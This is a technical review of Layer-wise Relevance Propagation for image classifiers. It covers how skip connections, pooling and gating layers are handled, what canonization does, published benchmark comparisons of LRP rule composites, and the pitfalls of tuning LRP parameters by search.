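PyTorch code usually writes the addition in a skip connection as a plain plus sign, not as a layer, so a composite can't attach a rule to it. The ordinary gradient applies instead. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so both branches receive the full relevance. If each branch conserves what it receives, the total doubles in every block. Over ResNet-50's 16 blocks, this would multiply the relevance by 65,536. Zennit's ResNet canonizer therefore replaces each addition with an explicit sum layer. It also merges the batch normalizations.

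The doubling also distorts the heatmap, because a path that bypasses the convolutions in every block would count as much as one whose branches supplied most of the activation. Dividing the finished heatmap by its largest value wouldn't correct this distortion.

### Negative branches

The proportional split has the same weakness as LRP-0. The main branch ends in a convolution without a ReLU, so its output can be negative and cancel part of the skip connection's output. If the skip connection contributes 3 and the main branch −2, the sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 3 and −2.

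This also creates a situation that doesn't arise inside a plain ReLU network, where a neuron with a negative total has no relevance to pass on. Here the last neuron of the main branch has a total of −2 and a relevance of −2. Suppose its inputs contribute 2, 1 and −5:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Generalized gamma 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.62 | −3.85 |
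| Alpha 2, beta 1 | −2.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| z-plus | −1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |

The first two inputs raised the block's output and the third lowered it. The alpha-beta and z-plus rules get the signs wrong, just as they do for a negative logit. In a ResNet, the presets EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 can therefore reverse signs in the middle of the network, even when the logit is positive. EpsilonGammaBox avoids the problem because Zennit's gamma rule is the generalized version.

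Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, use absolute values instead:

R_s = |h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) · R

R_m = |h_m| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) · R

They also tried simply giving half to each branch. With 3 from the skip connection, −2 from the main branch and a relevance of 1, the options are:

| Treatment of the addition | Skip connection | Main branch | Sum |
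|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Absolute values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No rule (plain gradient) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Splitting relevance by absolute values keeps the shares small and never reverses a sign, but it gives positive relevance to a branch that lowered the output. Bach and colleagues used this same split in 2015 as their example of a procedure that conserves relevance but is still misleading.

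Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 ImageNet photographs. They started the backward pass from the predicted probability instead of the logit, and the relevances added up to that probability at three depths in a ResNet-50. This follows from their formulas, since they use z-plus without biases in every layer with weights and bypass batch normalization, so no step can lose or add relevance. But their heatmaps then don't reflect the scales and shifts that merging would have moved into the weights and biases.

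They measured faithfulness with an insertion score and a deletion score. The insertion score is the average class probability as they add pixels to a blank image, most relevant first. The deletion score is the average as they remove pixels in the same order. Their main result is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, it was 0.545 for their method, 0.371 for Grad-CAM (a method that weights the maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients) and 0.011 for a baseline they list as the 2015 version of LRP.

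Most of this lead remains with an equal split, which scored 0.517. Sending no relevance through skip connections that leave their input unchanged scored 0.510 with either split. Rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels had a much larger effect. Without rounding, the score of one variant of the method fell from 0.510 to 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM.

Rounding adds no information about the network. The scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and rounding can only turn different values into ties, so the gain must come from the order in which the software takes tied pixels. Perhaps it adds or removes neighbouring pixels together, which leaves more natural-looking images. The experiment supports sending relevance through the skip connections and, more weakly, using absolute values. It doesn't compare either with the proportional split on a canonized network.

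Some blocks also shrink the image, and their skip connection then contains a 1×1 convolution with stride 2. This convolution reads only one position in four, so all the relevance on the skip connection goes to those positions, which can leave a grid in the heatmap. Nyiri and Gibaru instead enlarge the skip connection's relevance map to the size of the block's input. They found that artifacts appear if the two branches' relevances differ in magnitude, so they normalize both before adding them.

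### Average and max pooling

Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so LRP-0 gives each activation a share in proportion to its size. For a patch with activations 4, 2, 2 and 0 and a relevance of 1:

| Treatment | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, proportional | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average pooling, plain gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Max pooling, winner takes all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

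The plain gradient conserves relevance here but assigns a quarter of it to an activation of zero. In ResNets, the last pooling layer averages each detector over the whole image, so the plain gradient would spread each detector's relevance evenly over all positions and erase the location of the evidence at the top of the network. Zennit's LRP presets use the proportional split.

Max pooling needs no rewriting in Zennit because its gradient goes only to the largest activation, which is the intended LRP behaviour. Operations that only move values, such as cropping or concatenating layer outputs, need no rewriting either. Otsuki and colleagues treat max pooling as a linear layer under z-plus. Replacing it with average pooling, as Montavon does, avoids abrupt changes when a different activation becomes the largest, but assigns some relevance to activations that the network discarded.

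### Gates in EfficientNet

EfficientNet multiplies activations by one another. In each block, a small side network averages each detector's activations over the whole image and uses these averages to compute a gate between 0 and 1 for each detector. The block then multiplies each detector's activations by its gate, so evidence from one part of the image can strengthen or weaken a detector everywhere.

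LRP-0 does not specify how to split relevance between two factors of a product, because the factors do not make separate additive contributions to it. Suppose an activation of 4 is multiplied by a gate of 0.5, and the product, 2, has a relevance of 2. Using the plain gradient for this step multiplies the relevance by the other factor, so the activation gets 1 (2 × 0.5) and the gate gets 8 (2 × 4).

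The simplest repair is to treat the gate as a constant weight. The activation then gets all of the relevance, 2, and the side network gets none. This conserves relevance and keeps the evidence at its position in the image, but the heatmap can't show why the gate was open. If water in the image opened the gate of a feather detector, the water gets no relevance. Splitting the relevance equally between the two factors would give the water some, but the side network starts from averages over the whole image, so much of its share would spread across the image.

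EfficientNet also uses an activation function that gives slightly negative values instead of zero for negative totals. Merging its batch normalizations doesn't change this, so z-plus and alpha-beta can still reverse signs in its hidden layers.

### Measured effects of canonization

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with bypassing in 2020, and judged the heatmaps by eye. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, merging gave convolutional networks heatmaps with a clearer contrast between object and background. Both treatments failed in networks made of dense layers, where the heatmaps lit up the whole centre of the image. They suggest the digits' fixed position as a possible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their dense network without batch normalization gave good heatmaps for the same digits. They expected a good heatmap to mark the pixels a person would mark, which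 tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network.

*Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* measured the effect of canonization, which earlier work had explored only qualitatively. It found that canonization improved rule-based explanations for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, both with batch normalization.

Pahde and colleagues ran a broader comparison, released in 2022 and published at a computer-vision workshop in 2023. They computed heatmaps for four ImageNet networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and a DenseNet) with and without canonization, using three methods, including EpsilonPlus and a composite with alpha 2 and beta 1. They scored the heatmaps on six measures covering concentration, noise, faithfulness, location and class sensitivity. The VGG-16 must have been the version with batch normalization layers, because the plain version has no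 such layers to merge.

The results were mixed:

| Network and method | Measure | Without canonization | With canonization |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, EpsilonPlus | Relevance mass on the object | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16, EpsilonPlus | Perturbation score | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0, alpha 2, beta 1 | Perturbation score | 0.29 | 0.20 |

On VGG-16, canonization moved another 7% of the relevance onto the object and made the ranking of regions slightly more faithful. On ResNet-18, the perturbation score stayed the same. This is consistent with the benefits reported earlier for this network, because a heatmap can improve on one measure and not on another. The perturbation score depends only on the order of the regions, so it can stay the same even when conservation fails.

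The loss on EfficientNet-B0 is three times as large as the gain on VGG-16. The cause can't be determined from these two numbers, but negative activations are a plausible one. Canonization gives each layer the form that the alpha-beta formula requires, but the layer's inputs still violate the rule's assumption that activations are positive. In that case, the network may have scored better without canonization only because its errors offset each other by chance.

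For ResNets, the arithmetic is a stronger reason to canonize than these scores are, because relevance that doubles in every block can't be interpreted as a share of the logit. For EfficientNet, it would be sensible to run a perturbation test with the intended composite, both with and without canonization, before relying on either version.

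## Tests of composites against a single rule

Before 2019, researchers who used composites justified them by how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues then measured how much relevance falls on the object named by the class label. Composites scored much higher than a single rule on one set of photographs and slightly higher on another. In a later test, where a question determines which object matters, the best configuration used z-plus in every hidden layer.

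### Two networks and a box around the object

The 2019 test included four composites. All of them used LRP-0 or a very small epsilon in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. They differed in whether alpha was 1 or 2 and whether the first layer used the flat rule. The uniform rules were LRP-0, alpha 1 (z-plus) and alpha 2. The table leaves out uniform epsilon because it gave the same results as LRP-0.

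Kohlbrenner and colleagues used two networks. The first, CaffeNet, was trained on photographs from Pascal VOC 2012 and tested on about 10,000 from VOC 2007. Many of the test photographs show several kinds of object, and the researchers explained every class present in each one, which gave about 15,000 heatmaps. The second network, VGG-16, was tested on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with one labelled class each. For both networks, the researchers explained only correct classes, even when the network had predicted another. Both datasets include bounding boxes, which are rectangles that mark where the labelled objects are.

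The basic score is the share of positive relevance inside the box:

μ = positive relevance inside the box / positive relevance in the whole image

A large box contains a lot of relevance by chance, so a second score corrects for size:

μ_w = μ · (area of the image / area of the box)

A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly has a weighted score of 1. If a box covers 10% of the image and holds 30% of the relevance, the weighted score is 3.

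In the next table, "small" is the average unweighted score for boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU.

| Method | VOC, weighted | VOC, unweighted | VOC, small | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, unweighted | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 0.307 | 1.902 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
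| Composite, alpha 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 0.276 | 1.797 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 1.704 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| Composite, alpha 1, flat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 0.301 | 1.704 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| Uniform LRP-0 | 2.128 | 0.480 | 0.236 | 1.347 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Uniform alpha 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 0.205 | 1.702 | 0.706 | 0.332 |
| Uniform alpha 1 | 1.486 | 0.403 | 0.163 | 1.609 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
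| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 0.212 | 1.640 | 0.710 | 0.312 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

One row label differs between versions of the paper. The revised version labels two ImageNet rows as uniform alpha 2, with weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702. The first version, from October 2019, gives 1.797 to the alpha 2 composite without the flat rule. The first version's label must be correct, because the experiment had four composites and the revised ImageNet rows name only three. With the revised label, a uniform rule would wrongly appear to have clearly beaten both alpha 1 composites on the weighted score.

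### How large the advantage is

On VOC, every composite beats every uniform rule on all three scores. On ImageNet, uniform alpha 2 nearly ties with the alpha 1 composites on the weighted score (1.702 against 1.704). On the unweighted score, both uniform alpha rules beat three of the four composites and lose only to the alpha 2 composite with the flat rule.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning the rules' parameters. This is true on VOC, where changing from uniform alpha 1 to the alpha 1 composite raises the weighted score by 1.18, while changing to uniform alpha 2 raises it by only 0.36. On ImageNet, the same two changes raise the score by nearly equal amounts, 0.095 and 0.093. Adding the flat rule to the alpha 2 composite raises it slightly more, by 0.105.

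The flat rule makes almost no difference to the alpha 1 composite on ImageNet. A neuron in VGG-16's first layer takes input from nine pixels, and both z-plus and the flat rule divide its relevance among those pixels without changing the sign. Swapping the rules therefore moves relevance by at most two pixels in each direction, too little to affect a score based on boxes. Under alpha 2, however, a neuron with negative relevance gives positive relevance to inputs that contribute negatively. If such neurons respond to something outside the box, alpha 2 in the first layer puts positive relevance there, which the flat rule doesn't do. This probably explains why the flat rule helped only the alpha 2 composites.

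The weighted and unweighted scores rank composites and single rules differently on ImageNet because composites do better on small objects and worse on large ones. For boxes that cover up to half the image, the alpha 2 composite without the flat rule scores 0.505 and uniform alpha 2 scores 0.496. Over all boxes, the composite scores 0.693 and the uniform rule 0.706, so the uniform rule must lead by more than 0.013 on the largest boxes.

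Small boxes deserve more weight because almost any heatmap scores well when the box fills most of the image. In the examples that Kohlbrenner and colleagues show, Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed with the class, yet it has the second-best unweighted score on ImageNet. But the weighting favors small objects rather heavily. An object that covers 1% of the image and gets 20% of the relevance scores 20, as much as sixteen objects that each cover 80% and get all of it. The "small" columns are a safer basis for comparison because no single object can dominate them. In those columns, every composite beats every uniform rule on both datasets, with a narrowest lead of 0.347 to 0.332 on ImageNet.

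### What the score does with negative relevance

The score ignores negative relevance, which helps composites in photographs with several objects. Suppose a heatmap for "cat" has a relevance of 6 on the cat, −3 on a dog beside it and 1 on the background. Its score is 6/7, or 0.86. A heatmap with 3 on the dog instead of −3 would score 6/10, or 0.6.

The lower score is fair if the dog really counted against "cat". But the test can't show whether it did, and a rule that wrongly made the dog's relevance negative would improve its score just as much. Uniform z-plus can't improve its score this way because it creates no negative relevance. Kohlbrenner and colleagues observe that the alpha-beta rules tend to mark every object in the image, which lowers their scores more on VOC than on ImageNet.

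LRP-0 is at a different disadvantage, because the test discards negative relevance. Suppose the background of its heatmap alternates between pixels with relevance 1 and −1. These sum to zero, so the background as a whole contributed nothing to the class score, but the test still counts the 1s as relevance outside the box. Averaging the heatmap over small patches before scoring would remove this penalty. LRP-0's low scores therefore show that its heatmaps are noisy, which is a problem for readers, but not that LRP-0 credits the background as a whole.

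### Whether the networks rely on the object

A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the network used the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that both datasets may contain misleading context, so they tested whether the networks relied on the object. They replaced the pixels either inside or outside the box with average values from the training images, then measured how much the correct class's logit changed relative to the area covered. By this measure, covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background in both networks, especially when the object was small.

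This supports the assumption for the average photograph, but it doesn't establish what score a faithful heatmap should get. If a network takes 70% of its evidence from a boat and 30% from the water around it, a faithful heatmap scores about 0.7. A heatmap with 90% of its relevance on the boat would score higher but be less faithful. The check shows that the boat matters more than an equal area of water, but the test's ideal score is still 1.

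On small ImageNet objects, uniform LRP-0 scores 0.236 and the best composite scores 0.397, a gap that is probably too large to come from context alone. A difference of one or two hundredths, like that between uniform alpha 2 and the alpha 1 composites, is harder to interpret, because the heatmap with less relevance on the object might be the one that correctly shows the network's use of context.

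### Questions that decide which object matters

Arras and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by using computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. The answer to each simple question comes from only one object. They explained a Relation Network, which has four convolutional layers that describe the image at a grid of positions. The network pairs up these positions, attaches an encoding of the question to each pair and passes the result through four dense layers. It then adds up the outputs for all pairs and uses three more dense layers to choose among 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the comparison used only the questions it got right.

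They tried several assignments of rules, with epsilon at 0.001 wherever they used the epsilon rule:

| Configuration | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus in the hidden layers, box rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Epsilon in the last three layers, z-plus below, box rule at the input | Same as the best or slightly lower | Same as the best or slightly lower |
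| Epsilon in all dense layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers | Consistently lower | Consistently lower |
| Epsilon in every layer | Very low | Very low |

The best-performing method is technically a composite, because the input layer has its own rule, which added 0.05 to the mass accuracy. The result contradicts the usual advice for dense layers, since replacing z-plus with epsilon there never improved results and sometimes made them worse. The EpsilonPlus preset assigns rules by layer type, so on this network it would use epsilon in all seven dense layers, which gave consistently worse results. Using epsilon only in the last three layers, as an argument based on layer position would suggest, made results little or no worse, and it tied with the best-performing method on questions about colour.

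Z-plus may have done so well because the dense layers receive the question along with the image. These layers can switch off neurons for pairs of positions that don't matter to the question, and those neurons pass back no relevance. Z-plus can therefore highlight the right object without preserving any difference between the possible answers. An ordinary classifier receives no question, so it depends on the rules in the upper layers to keep the explanations of "cat" and "dog" apart.

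Arras and colleagues computed heatmaps only for the answer the network gave. If it answered "metal" to a question about an object's material, they didn't compute a heatmap for "rubber", which might have been identical under z-plus. They suggest that the convergence Sixt and colleagues found may matter only in very deep networks, since it did not seem to harm heatmaps in their own 12-layer network. But their scores aren't enough to confirm this without heatmaps for other answers.

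The 0.85 comes from squaring the relevance in each colour channel and adding the squares, which scored best among the ways of combining channels. Squaring favours concentrated heatmaps. If one pixel inside the mask has a relevance of 3 and three pixels outside have 1 each, the mask contains half of the relevance but 75% of the squared relevance. The score is useful for ranking methods on this benchmark, but it doesn't mean that 85% of the relevance was on the target.

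They also chose the best configuration on the same simple questions for which they report these scores. On 100,000 more complex questions about the same images, that configuration still had a higher mass accuracy than applying z-plus in every layer (0.82 compared with 0.78), measured with the strictest masks and excluding counting questions.

One of the network's mistakes shows why the evaluation excluded wrong answers. Asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". The heatmaps suggest it had used a small brown cylinder instead. LRP's mass accuracy for this question was 0.0, like every other method's, even though the LRP heatmap probably identified the object the network had used.

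### Synthetic graphs

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* compares four uniform rules on artificial graphs of 8 to 12 connected nodes, each with one number attached. In each task, the numbers at certain nodes determine the class. The "hub" task uses a central node and its neighbours, the "pathway" task a connected group of five nodes, the "cascade" task five nodes with graded strengths, and the "needle" task a single node. The network has three graph layers, in which each node combines its own value with those of its neighbours, followed by an average over all nodes and one linear layer.

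The table gives the share of positive relevance on the nodes that determine the class:

| Rule in every layer | Hub | Pathway | Cascade | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Gamma | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Alpha-beta | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| z-plus | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

This is nearly the reverse of the result on the Relation Network, where z-plus did well and uniform epsilon did badly. Much of the difference may come from how the rules handle negative inputs. In these graphs, the important nodes have clearly positive numbers in one class and clearly negative numbers in the other. The paper's version of z-plus replaces negative inputs with zero, so in about half of the graphs the nodes that determined the class can receive hardly any relevance. On the first three tasks, z-plus scores between 0.56 and 0.59, close to the score of about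 0.5 that a rule would get if it were right for one class and wrong for the other.

The alpha-beta scores also suggest a problem with signs. On the hub task, 84% of the absolute relevance was on the right nodes but only 59% of the positive relevance was, so much of the relevance on those nodes must have been negative. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how these rules behave on negative inputs than of how they behave in hidden layers. It is also hard to reproduce, because the methods section gives no values for gamma, alpha or beta.

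The four rules' scores on the needle task are too close to rank them. The network was right only about 80% of the time, so its mistakes may have lowered the scores. Elsewhere in the same paper, the epsilon rule scored 0.60 on a network with perfect accuracy on this task, compared with 0.22 on this one. That gap is several times as large as any difference between the four rules, so the trained network seems to matter more here than the choice of rule.

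### Evidence against a class, and sleep recordings

Sometimes a correct explanation has to include a lot of negative relevance. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a convolutional network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more area in a picture. The task is simple enough that they could derive the correct explanation from it. This is one of two synthetic benchmarks for geoscience that they published that year, and they tested LRP along with other methods.

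Suppose circular frames cover 300 pixels and square frames cover 250. The circles are evidence for the answer "circular", the squares are evidence against it, and the answer depends on the difference of 50 pixels. If the logit is positive, using z-plus in every layer can show where the circles are but can't mark the squares as evidence against the answer. A composite with LRP-0 in the upper layers can pass negative relevance down to the squares. A score that counts only positive relevance, like the one used on VOC and ImageNet, wouldn't show whether the composite had marked the squares correctly or left them blank.

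For most real data, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers compare LRP with another method. *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* (Ellis, Sendi and colleagues, 2023) does this for a network that identifies sleep stages from brain activity, eye movements and muscle activity. It adds up the relevance for each of the three signals and compares the totals with the effect of removing a signal. It uses the same rule in every layer, either z-plus or epsilon, and tests epsilon at 0.01 and 100.

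The methods mostly ranked brain activity as the most important signal. For REM sleep, only one epsilon setting ranked all three signals in the same order as removing them did. The text gives that setting as 0.1, but the methods section lists two other values, so it's unclear which one matched. Ellis and colleagues note that removing a signal measures how sensitive the network is to losing it, while LRP estimates how much the network relied on it for a particular recording. The two results can therefore differ without either being wrong. Ellis and colleagues didn't test a composite, but they suggest that using different rules in different parts of the network might improve the explanations.

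### Why the winners differ

Samek worked on both of the localization tests that include composites, and Binder and Lapuschkin worked on the earlier one. All three helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in LRP outperforming other methods, but less of a stake in which LRP configuration won. The Relation Network result is more credible because it went against a recommendation that Samek had helped to publish. The graph and sleep studies come from other groups, but they tested only uniform rules.

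Depth is one possible reason for the different results. LRP-0 beat both uniform alpha rules on CaffeNet but came last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering in the deeper network, since they count 13 layers in CaffeNet and 21 in VGG-16. The good results for epsilon on the shallow graph network fit this explanation. The Relation Network fits less well, because uniform epsilon did very badly there even though the network has only 12 layers.

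How the images were encoded may have contributed to that failure. Arras and colleagues scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 without subtracting the average, so the grey background had values well above zero. They note that Gradient × Input would probably have done better on centred images, where the background would be close to zero and receive little relevance. The same should apply to uniform epsilon, which is close to LRP-0 at a setting of 0.001. If so, part of its poor result comes from the input layer and could be fixed there without changing the rules in higher layers. Arras and colleagues suspect a wider cause in the spatial structure of image networks, because the epsilon rule had worked well on text and other sequences.

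The number of objects that could receive relevance also matters. Composites had their largest lead on VOC, where the heatmap for a photograph of a cat and a dog has to separate two classes that the network detected together. Their lead was small on ImageNet, where highlighting the main object is enough in most photographs. The Relation Network's scenes contain many objects, but each question was already about one of them.

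The 2019 test can't show whether depth or competition between objects explains the difference in results, because the shallower network was tested on the crowded photographs and the deeper one on photographs with a single labelled class. Testing an ImageNet-trained CaffeNet on the same 50,000 photographs as VGG-16 would help separate the two. Depth would be the better explanation if LRP-0 again beat the uniform alpha rules, but if it fell behind them, the difference would more likely come from the photographs.

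## Setting the parameters by search

No composite did best on every test, so anyone explaining a new network has to choose rules and parameter values for it. They can copy the values from an earlier study, keep whichever settings give convincing heatmaps, or search by scoring many settings and keeping the best. Searching is the most systematic option, but the result depends on which score is used. A high score is also weak evidence for a heatmap if the researcher chose the settings to maximize that score.

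### Settings in three applied studies

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explains a convolutional network (GoogLeNet) that detects tumours in small patches of tissue images. The paper uses the epsilon rule with an epsilon of 1 in the dense layer and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, citing earlier results by Montavon and colleagues as the reason.

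Even an epsilon as large as 1 can't filter anything within a patch here, because the network has only one dense layer and only the output neuron of the explained class has relevance there. Epsilon therefore shrinks all the shares by the same factor. However, it affects comparisons between patches, which the study puts on a common scale. If the backward pass starts at the logit, the dense layer passes down a relevance of 9.1 for a patch with a logit of 10 and 0.5 for a patch with a logit of 1, so their ratio rises from 10 to 18.

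Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, classify brain scans, for example to detect Alzheimer's disease. They set beta to 4, which makes alpha 5, and the only reason they give is that this worked well in practice. With these values, the example neuron, with contributions of 2, 2 and −3 and a relevance of 1, would give its inputs 2.5, 2.5 and −4. The absolute values of these shares add up to 9, compared with 7 under LRP-0, so at this setting the alpha-beta rule no longer keeps the shares small. Over four layers, the absolute total could grow by a factor of up to 6,561, compared with 81 for alpha 2, beta 1.

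Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, follow the four-zone scheme on VGG-19. They use LRP-0 in the top five layers, an epsilon of 0.25 in the next six, a gamma of 0.05 below that and the box rule at the pixels. They cite guidance from Montavon and colleagues, but Montavon's tutorial sets gamma to 0.25 for VGG-16. At a gamma of 0.05, the example neuron's shares are 1.75, 1.75 and −2.5, and their absolute total of 6 is closer to the LRP-0 total than to the total of 4 at a gamma of 0.25.

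Citing earlier work is a better reason for choosing parameter values than personal impression, because it leaves researchers less room to pick whichever values give a flattering heatmap. This reason is stronger for VGG-19, which closely resembles VGG-16, than for a network with a different architecture. None of the reasons shows that the values suit the network being explained.

### A grid of 2,592 settings

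Pahde and colleagues tested values of gamma on a VGG-13 with batch normalization. They divided the network into four groups: convolutional layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the dense layers. Each group could have a gamma of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. They ran each combination with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 runs.

Robustness to small changes in the image depended mainly on gamma in the lowest layers, and gamma in other layers had no effect. This is plausible because the lowest layers pass their shares directly to the pixels, where large opposing shares show up as noise. Class sensitivity depended mostly on gamma in the dense layers, which makes sense if classes first differ in the weights of their output neurons.

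A high gamma in the lowest layers seemed to improve faithfulness, localization and concentration, because it made the heatmaps less noisy. But the best combination for the whole network differed for each measure. Canonization also strongly affected which gamma in the lowest layers was most faithful, so a value tuned on the original network may not suit the canonized one.

The published curves show the effect of one group at a time, averaged over the 216 combinations for the other three, which can hide interactions between groups. Suppose a score is 0.6 when exactly one of two groups has a high gamma, and 0.2 otherwise. In each group, high and low gamma then both average 0.4, so neither group seems to matter, even though setting exactly one of them high triples the score. Choosing each group's best value from its own curve can therefore give a poor combination.

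The grid varied only gamma, so it can't show whether a filtering epsilon in the middle layers or a box rule at the input would have done better.

### Choosing the measure chooses the heatmap

The same disagreement appears among ready-made methods. These are the scores of Pahde and colleagues for a canonized VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs:

| Measure | Better if | Excitation Backprop | Alpha 2, beta 1 composite | EpsilonPlus |
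|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | High | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Perturbation score | High | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Rank accuracy | High | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mass accuracy | High | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Similarity between classes | Low | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Each method outperforms all the others on at least one measure. The two accuracy measures rank the methods differently, although both use the same boxes around the objects. A researcher who cared only about stability would choose Excitation Backprop, which gives practically the same heatmap for every class.

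Optimizing a single measure can also select a clearly worse explanation. On DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop had a sparseness of 0.66 without canonization and 0.62 with it. But canonization raised the perturbation score from 0.15 to 0.31 and the rank accuracy from 0.58 to 0.72. A search that optimized only sparseness would therefore have chosen the network without canonization. According to Pahde and colleagues, that network's heatmaps often focus on small groups of pixels that don't reflect what the model does.

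The choice of method has to depend on the purpose of the heatmap. Someone asking why a network preferred "cat" to "dog" needs class sensitivity, even if that means somewhat less stability. Combining the measures into one number still requires someone to choose the weights, and discarding every method that another beats on all measures would eliminate none of the three in the table above.

### Why a tuned score is weak evidence

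If a researcher tries many settings and reports the best perturbation score as evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, part of that score may be luck. If 1,296 settings were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.03 too high on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because settings tested on the same images share much of their error. Scoring the chosen setting again on images not used in the search removes this bias.

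The researcher also needs a second measure that relies on different assumptions, because new images don't correct the faults of the first. If sparseness led the search to a setting that puts most of the relevance on a few arbitrary pixels, that setting would score just as well on new images. Mass accuracy is a poor check on rank accuracy because both assume that the network uses the object inside the box. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. They recommend using several diverse measures and reporting where the measures disagree.

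A planted shortcut makes a good second test. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which researchers insert words that give away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether the explanation ranks them near the top. The histopathology study did something similar with images by adding an artificial corruption correlated with one class.

That study also shows the danger of tuning the rules to match what people expect to see. The researchers used 8,486 cells marked by a pathologist to check whether the relevance fell on cancer cells. If they had chosen the LRP rules to maximize this agreement, they would have tended to reject settings that showed the network relying on the corruption. Revealing such errors was one of the study's main purposes.

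Jang and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of each image that had helped them recognize an object, then compared these regions with LRP heatmaps. If they had tuned gamma to maximize the overlap, the overlap would no longer have been good evidence that people and networks use the same regions. They applied the same rules to an ordinary VGG-19 and to one trained on noisy images, so the difference between the networks is more informative than the amount of overlap. That amount also depends on how they blurred the heatmaps and where they set the cut-off for a relevant pixel.

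Comparing the tuned composite with a fixed one chosen before the search shows how much the tuning gained. If the fixed composite scores 0.38 on new images and the tuned one scores 0.39, the search achieved little. Testing on a second dataset helps show whether a result generalizes. On ImageNet, canonization lowered the perturbation score of the alpha 2, beta 1 composite for EfficientNet-B0. Pahde and colleagues found the same on Pascal VOC, where the score dropped from 0.18 to 0.11, so the loss is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

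### Searching for settings that serve a task

When relevance scores are used for another task, one can tune LRP on the result of that task. Pruning, for example, makes a network smaller by removing the parts that contribute least. *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi et al., 2024) optimizes the settings of attribution methods for pruning. The pruned network's accuracy on new images is a fair measure of success because accuracy is the goal rather than a proxy for explanation quality.

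Settings that work well for pruning may not give good heatmaps. Pruning needs a ranking of neurons over many images, while a heatmap has to divide relevance among the pixels of one image. A search based on pruning also can't help choose between the box and flat rules at the pixels, because the first layer's rule applies only after relevance has reached the hidden neurons and so doesn't affect which ones are pruned.

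Pahde and colleagues suggest another target: LRP settings that imitate a more computationally intensive method such as SHAP. SHAP estimates each feature's average effect over many combinations of present and absent features. Imitating it could save computation, but LRP would also depend on SHAP's assumptions. Sarpong and Commey point out that the values SHAP aims to compute depend on what replaces an absent feature. A close match would therefore show that LRP had reproduced one version of SHAP, but not that either method was faithful.

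### Removing the parameters with relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru try to avoid tuning altogether. Their relative LRP replaces the denominator of LRP-0 by the number of inputs. For a dense layer whose neurons have M inputs each, the rule is

R_i = (1/M) Σ_j a_i w_ij R_j

This formula stays bounded when a neuron's total is close to zero. The example neuron's shares are 0.67, 0.67 and −1, so it passes on a third of its relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru say that relative LRP satisfies conservation up to a factor, but a neuron without a bias passes on z_j / M times its relevance, so the factor differs between neurons. The pixel relevances are therefore not portions of the logit in the usual sense.

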